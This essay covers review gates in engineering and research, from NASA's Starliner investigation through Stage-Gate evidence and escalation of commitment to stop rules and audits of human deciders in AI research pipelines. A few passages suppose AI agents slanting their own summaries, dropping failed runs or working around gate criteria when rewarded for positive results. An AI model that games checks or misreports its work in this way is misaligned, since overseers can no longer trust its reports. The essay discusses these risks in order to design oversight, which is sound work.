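NASA already had its technical authorities and dissent procedure in place when two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule in June 2024. Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* reports that the capsule had propulsion problems and lost manoeuvrability on a mission planned for eight to 14 days. NASA eventually brought the capsule home without a crew, and the astronauts returned in another company's spacecraft.

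In February 2026 NASA released the findings of an independent investigation into the crewed Starliner flight and classified it as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that managers had berated safety engineers and ignored dissenting views. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, said the failures in decision-making and leadership were more troubling than those in the hardware. KQ2 reports that he thinks Starliner should not have carried a crew on that flight.

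Isaacman took over NASA in December 2025, so he was criticising decisions made before his time, with the benefit of hindsight. But the investigators had finished their report in November, before he arrived. In NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), he points out that Boeing built the capsule but NASA accepted it and launched the astronauts. Boeing told NASASpaceflight (2026) that the report would reinforce its work to improve the vehicle.

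Starliner resembles Challenger in that NASA approved a crewed flight after thrusters had already failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022. It is harder to tell whether NASA's managers had come to see the failures as normal or believed they had fixed them. The clearer lesson is that a right to dissent is of little use if people suffer for exercising it.

The events after the flight also show that a numerical threshold can fail to prompt an inquiry when people with a stake in the outcome decide whether to apply it. An incident counts as a Type A mishap if it causes more than $2 million in damage. Starliner's costs were more than a hundred times that, yet NASA did not at first call the flight a mishap. Isaacman attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation.

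### Using engineering reviews in AI research

NASA does not put most of its research through the full sequence of reviews. It manages ordinary research and technology projects under separate rules, but moves them to the space flight rules in certain cases, such as when a mission directly depends on them. Basic and applied research is also exempt from the detailed cost tracking that NASA requires of its large flight projects.

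The sequence of design reviews assumes a stable design. A telescope's requirements can stay much the same for ten years, so it makes sense to fix them first and measure every later design against them. But a research question may turn out to be the wrong one. The published paper from Trehan and Chopra's pipeline came from asking why a method had failed, and a formal requirements review would have made that change of direction harder. Cost forecasts also need a record of similar projects, which a new line of research doesn't have.

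A full-size training run is much more like a telescope. By the time it begins, the company has settled the data, the code and the settings, and a mistake could waste months. A critical design review would suit this point well. The company could also adopt NASA's rule that new technology must either be ready or have a backup. For the new data filter, this would mean keeping a copy of the text the old filter selected, so the run could go ahead without the new one.

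NASA rates a technology's readiness on a nine-level scale, based on where and how engineers have tested it. In one of its examples, a team planning a six-metre telescope first tests one-metre mirrors at the temperature of space and extrapolates to the full size. The next level requires a prototype that addresses all the critical scaling problems. Many AI methods, like the one-metre mirrors, have been tested only at small scale, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Stating the tested scale on a report's front page would make this limitation harder for the decision-maker to overlook.

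Other features work even if the question keeps changing. Entrance criteria are the easiest to copy, because software can check that the code, seeds, logs and failed runs are all present before a person spends time on them. Separating the assessment from the decision also takes little effort. The assessor must lose nothing by reporting a problem, which rules out a researcher whose bonus depends on the launch. An AI reviewer has no such stake, but it may share the errors of an agent built on the same model.

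Dissent needs a guaranteed route to the decider. Otherwise a warning can go unheeded, as happened with the one in AutoResearchClaw's cross-validation run and the objection from Thiokol's engineers. A pipeline could attach every unresolved warning to the decision record and require the decider to sign for each one. If the same warning recurs across projects, someone outside the team should investigate it, even if the projects turned out well.

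NASA also reviews a spacecraft after launch. The team must show that the spacecraft is performing as predicted, or that they understand the difference well enough to predict its later performance. This would be a good test for a newly adopted data filter. If a model gains five points when the company predicted two from its experiments, and the company can't explain the difference, it should find the cause before using the filter again.

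## Why do gates become formalities or block unusual work?

Some gates become formalities that almost every project passes, while others apply criteria so rigid that they stop the most original work. An organisation can have both problems at once if its deciders approve familiar projects without reading them and stop unusual ones. Companies that develop new products have long experience of both problems and have tried several remedies.

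### Gates without teeth

Robert Cooper, whose model made gates popular, is also a leading critic of how companies use them. In an article on overloaded development pipelines, he writes that many gates lack "teeth". Managers hold the meetings but rarely end a project, and at many of the firms he investigated, they never intended to.

He calls an approval without staff or money a "hollow go". Managers can approve any number of projects this way, so every project ends up short of people. One company he describes had only 26 full-time staff for 16 active projects that needed about 61. After ranking the projects, the managers put ten on hold, which tripled the staff on five of the other six. An AI pipeline has the same problem if deciders approve more experiments than its chips can run. A fixed budget forces them to choose, although some good projects then have to wait.

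Many gate meetings produce no decision. In *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, Cooper and Edgett (2012) surveyed 211 businesses. In about half of these businesses, the meetings served mainly as project updates. Only 37.3% said their decision-makers usually made high-quality contributions, and 39.1% checked whether projects followed the process.

Among the most successful businesses, 85% had specific criteria for go and stop decisions, compared with about a quarter of the least successful. But the businesses rated their own success, and the published percentages are consistent with groups of only about 20 and 27 companies. Both authors also ran organisations that promote Stage-Gate, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures but some reason to credit the method for the successes. As Trott, Baxter and colleagues point out in *The changing context of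 innovation management*, the method began as a description of what high-performing firms did. Such a description can't show whether weaker firms did the same things.

Cooper puts no number on "rarely", and the few measured approval rates vary widely. The software change boards at financial firms approved over 90% of major changes, while 28% of drug programmes pass phase II. A drug company decides just after a trial that can produce clearly bad results, whereas a change board mostly reads what the applicants have written.

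The later success of approved projects is also hard to interpret. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, 2026) cites survey data in which only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market, and calls this worse than a coin toss. That rate should instead be compared with the rate managers would get by choosing proposals at random, which may not be 50%. Suppose 15 of 100 proposals would succeed, and managers approve 40, including 12 of the 15. Their success rate is 30%, twice what they would get by choosing at random. If 30 of the 100 would have succeeded, the same 12 successes would be no better than random selection.

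### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of an earlier decision to pursue it. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw tested it on 240 students, who made investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had chosen. After seeing five years of results, all the students divided another $20 million between the divisions. They were most committed to the earlier choice if they had made it themselves and it had gone badly.

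Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division chosen the first time.

| Result of the first choice | Own choice | Someone else's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Did well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
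| Did badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People put less money into failing divisions than into successful ones, but they gave a failing division $1.42 million more if they had chosen it themselves than if they had not. The gap was even larger for successful divisions, so people seem to be attached to their own decisions in general rather than having a special urge to rescue failures.

Other tests have produced conflicting results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek et al., 2021) found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. None of these people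 had spent two years on a project or promised their boss that it would work, so the experiments may understate the pressure on people making real decisions. Lilly, for example, continued work on its drug X32 for two years after brain scans suggested that it would fail.

Continuing with a disappointing project can also be the right decision. Suppose a project should cost $80,000 and bring in $100,000. After spending $60,000, the team lowers the expected income to $40,000. The company should still continue, because finishing the project costs only another $20,000. Cooper recommends dividing a project's updated value by the money or working days still needed to finish it, which leaves out what the company has already spent. As a project nears its end, less money and work remain, so even perfect deciders will stop few projects at a late gate, and most of the worthwhile stops have to come early.

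One proposed remedy for escalation is to have someone else make the next decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat Staw's work, lists mixed results for a 2022 study of changing who is responsible. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication of another remedy, making people answer for their decisions. Bringing in a new decider is still an easy precaution at a high-stakes gate, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on it.

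### What the decider sees and reads

A decider usually learns about a project from the people who want it to continue. In Cooper and Edgett's survey, a respondent from a consumer products firm said teams often set ambitious sales targets to win funding. Cooper and Zhao describe teams that treat getting through the gate as the goal and put their effort into slides and rehearsed presentations instead of testing the product.

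Shorter documents help with one part of this problem. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a medical device company, cut its gate reports from 90 pages to fewer than five and expected deciders to know the project before the meeting. People are more likely to read five pages, but the team chooses which 5% of the material they see. In an AI pipeline, the system that did the work often writes the summary too. The outside reviewers who accepted CodeScientist's paper on agents that acted at random had only the paper to judge from.

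A decider can rely less on the summary by opening a few runs at random. If 20% of the runs failed and the summary leaves out the failures, five randomly chosen runs will include at least one failure 67% of the time.

Routine approval also gives people a reason to stop reading. Suppose one project in 50 has a serious fault and a careful reading takes an hour. A decider who signs everything unread is right 49 times out of 50 and may never hear about the other case. Reading carefully would nearly always lead to the same decision. Someone who checked only the share of correct decisions would hardly notice that the decider had stopped reading.

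### Strict gates and novel products

Making every gate stricter can hurt novel products. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 product development projects that used Stage-Gate. Projects became less flexible when managers strictly applied objective criteria at successive gates. Teams on inflexible projects learned less, especially where technology was changing fast, and novel products sold worse as a result.

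The data filter shows how this could happen in research. Suppose the criteria require the new filter to raise test scores by one point. Halfway through, the system finds that the filter leaves scores unchanged but halves the text the model needs for training. That could be more valuable than the original goal, but it doesn't count toward passing the next gate, so the system keeps trying to raise the scores.

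Sethi and Iqbal used a survey, so other differences between the projects might explain part of the pattern. For example, managers may apply stricter criteria to projects that already worry them. Sales figures also exist only for products that reached the market, so the study provides evidence that strict gates can harm the projects they let through, but not of how many good projects they stopped.

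### Novel research proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau et al., 2016) reports the best experiment on how reviewers treat novel research. The experiment collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 faculty members at a medical school scored a random set of 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

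The researchers measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its standard subject keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. After adjusting for the topic, the proposal author's record and each reviewer's general strictness, they estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

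If the whole gap were bias, a highly novel proposal that deserved an 8 would get about 5.3, below the average score of 5.7.

The lower scores for novel proposals could also be partly correct, since nobody knows how good the proposals were and very novel ideas may fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues argue that reviewers should then have disagreed more about novel proposals, because risky projects can turn out very well or very badly, but their scores were no more spread out than the rest. This is suggestive, but reviewers who all allowed for the same high risk of failure could also have given similar scores.

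In the same experiment, reviewers who worked closest to a proposal's subject also scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did. The researchers think this is because experts notice more problems. If one proposal goes to close experts and another to outsiders, the first is at a disadvantage. An organisation can reduce this by having the same people review competing proposals.

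Checking a gate's decisions too soon can hide a bias against novelty. Nesvisky (2016) summarises research by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, who found that highly novel papers had less impact than others at first but more later. An organisation that judged its gate reviewers by citations after two years would reward them for being cautious. The papers studied had all passed peer review, so they don't show how the novel work that reviewers rejected would have fared.

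### Changes in product development

Cooper and Zhao mainly recommend making a conditional go the default, with conditions such as passing a customer test by a certain date. Decision-makers ask whether there is a good reason to stop, and spend most of the meeting choosing the next test. This lets more weak projects continue to avoid stopping good ones.

Proceeding by default makes sense when the next test is cheap. Suppose a strange idea has a 5% chance of working and would be worth $20,000 if it did. Most reviewers would give it a low score. But if a $200 pilot can reliably show whether the idea works, running it gains $800 on average after subtracting its cost. Proceeding by default is much more dangerous before an irreversible step, as it was when Challenger's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

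The evidence for conditional decisions is weak. Sethi and Iqbal found that conditional decisions did not reduce the harm from strict criteria. Cooper and Zhao's version also changes what happens by default, but they base it on argument and on what Zhao has seen at Chinese companies. They do not compare companies that adopted it with similar ones that didn't.

Many companies also use different tracks for different levels of risk. A major new product may go through five gates, while a small improvement has fewer gates and a more junior decision-maker. In Cooper and Edgett's survey, 75% of the best performers had a flexible process of this kind, twice the share among the worst performers. Some companies have a separate track for new technology, where the criteria are less financial and the team can repeat stages.

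Cooper also recommends "strategic buckets", fixed shares of the budget for different types of project. These are probably the best protection for unusual research. If reviewers mark down every highly novel idea by two points, those ideas will lose to ordinary ones, but the penalty makes no difference when novel ideas compete only with one another. A pipeline could reserve 10% of its computing budget for ideas unlike anything in its earlier work. The organisation would have to set that share in advance, and some of it would be spent on ideas that are unusual because they are bad.

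A third response is to combine gates with Agile, a way of working in short cycles that software developers popularised. Cooper describes the hybrid in remarks published by Planisware, a software vendor. The team divides the development stage into sprints of three or four weeks and must deliver a result at the end of each, "not a PowerPoint presentation". Between gates, the team can change direction as it learns.

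*Modified stage-gate regimes in new product development* surveyed 72 engineering managers in the car industry and found that companies changed their gates to become more efficient without significantly sacrificing novelty. With so few respondents, the survey could easily have missed a moderate loss of novelty.

Short cycles can also bring back the problem of gates that don't stop weak projects. Cooper and Zhao repeat a criticism of Agile as a "perpetual-go machine", in which a project moves from sprint to sprint and nobody asks whether it is still worth doing. They suggest a live dashboard of costs and prospects, with a gate meeting whenever the figures turn bad, but found no product that does this for new-product development. Cooper earlier proposed that project leaders raise a "red flag" when they fall behind or hit a technical problem, but this relies on the person with the most to lose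 if the project stops. In an AI pipeline, software can flag cost or delay, but it may not detect that a question has stopped being interesting.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Fixing the criteria before the results exist makes it harder for a team to lower the standard for a favourite project, or for a decider to reject a sound result because it is unwelcome.

Cooper reports that scoring models, which rate a project on a short list of written criteria, have predicted the success of new products with up to 83% accuracy before development. He also cites an estimate that only one in four projects entering development succeeds. If the models' test projects failed at that rate, predicting failure every time would have been 75% accurate, and the best model improved on that by only eight percentage points.

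Registered reports, the closest example from research, in effect put a human gate at experiment launch. Scientists send a journal their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the scientists carry it out as agreed.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

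A simple calculation shows how odd the 96% is. If half of all hypotheses are true, studies detect a true effect 80% of the time, and a false hypothesis passes 5% of the time, the share of positive results should be

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 42.5%

That is close to the figure for registered reports. Even if every hypothesis were true, such studies would produce only 80% positive results. To reach 96%, scientists would have to test almost only true hypotheses and almost never miss an effect. Far more likely, many negative results went unpublished or researchers adjusted their analyses until they got a positive result.

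The comparison can't show how much of the 52-point gap the format caused, because scientists chose whether to use it and may have saved it for risky ideas or for retesting findings they already doubted. It also can't separate the effect of journals accepting negative results from the effect of scientists having less freedom in their analysis. Scheel and colleagues cautiously call one or both of these effects a plausible factor. A lower share of positive results also doesn't prove that the research is better, since a badly run experiment can miss a real effect.

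The comparison also doesn't cover the plans that reviewers rejected. Those reviewers could be as hard on a novel plan as the medical school's reviewers were, so fixed criteria protect unusual results better than unusual questions.

Sethi and Iqbal found that strict and repeated criteria made projects inflexible. Fixed criteria mostly avoid this problem if they apply to a claim and not to the whole project. In the filter example, the system would record that the filter failed to raise scores, then propose a new claim about learning from less text, with its own criteria and new runs. The system could still change direction, but it couldn't present the second claim as its original aim.

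A journal's promise to publish also removes much of the reason to hide a failure. An organisation should similarly give its AI agents as much credit for a well-run negative result as for a positive one. If it ranks or trains them by how many positive results they produce, they have a reason to find a way around the criteria.

### Stop rules

A stop rule states in advance what will end a project. For the filter experiment, the rules might be

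- stop if the average gain over ten pairs of small models is below 0.2 points;
- stop if computing costs reach $2,000;
- stop after two redos;
- stop if the project misses the deadline for a condition attached to an earlier go.

Some of these rules can be evaluated before they are used. Suppose the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The first rule would stop a useless filter about 81% of the time and wrongly stop one with a true gain of 0.5 points about 9% of the time. An organisation that considers 9% too high can add more runs or lower the threshold.

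Software can apply these rules, so nobody has to volunteer to end a colleague's project. The decider should be able to override them by giving a written reason, because a rule can give the wrong result for a project that nobody anticipated.

### Signs of an empty gate

A gate is empty when its decisions make no useful difference to which projects continue. Some signs of this appear in the records a pipeline already keeps, although each can have an innocent explanation.

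| Record | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Approval a minute after opening a long file | The decider already knew the project well |
| Stops | None in 100 cases | Teams withdraw weak projects before the gate |
| Conditions attached to a go | Projects miss them and continue | The condition turned out not to matter, and the decider wrote down why |
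| Overruled stop rules | The decider overrules most of them | The rules are too strict |

Planting faults is a more direct test. An auditor inserts known errors, such as a weak baseline or a missing set of failed runs, into some cases and counts how many the decider catches. Deciders should know that such tests happen but not which cases are altered, and the harness must keep the altered cases from continuing through the pipeline.

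Ten planted faults are enough to detect a gate where nobody reads the material, because even a decider who catches only a quarter of such faults would miss all ten only about 6% of the time. Estimating what share of faults a working gate catches takes many more. If a decider catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The planted faults also need to resemble real ones, because a decider who catches crude errors may still miss subtle ones.

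The auditor should plant some sound but unusual projects as well. Otherwise, a decider could get a perfect score by stopping everything that looks odd.

A reversal rate measures how often a person changes the decision that the AI recommended. If someone reviews 200 cases and changes none of the recommendations, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. If each review takes an hour at $150, the organisation is then paying at least $10,000 for each changed decision. That could be reasonable at an adoption gate where a mistake costs $1 million, but not for a $21 experiment.

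A high reversal rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because the person may be changing decisions at random. To check this, two people can decide the same cases separately. If each approved 80% of cases at random, they would disagree on about 32% of them. If two people who actually review the cases have the same approval rate and disagree that often, their decisions agree no more than random ones would, even if they read each case carefully.

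An organisation can check for a bias against novelty by comparing the unusual and ordinary projects that only just passed a gate. If the unusual ones later succeed more often, the deciders probably held them to a higher standard. This check takes years of records in most fields, but a pipeline that runs hundreds of quick experiments could have enough cases within months.
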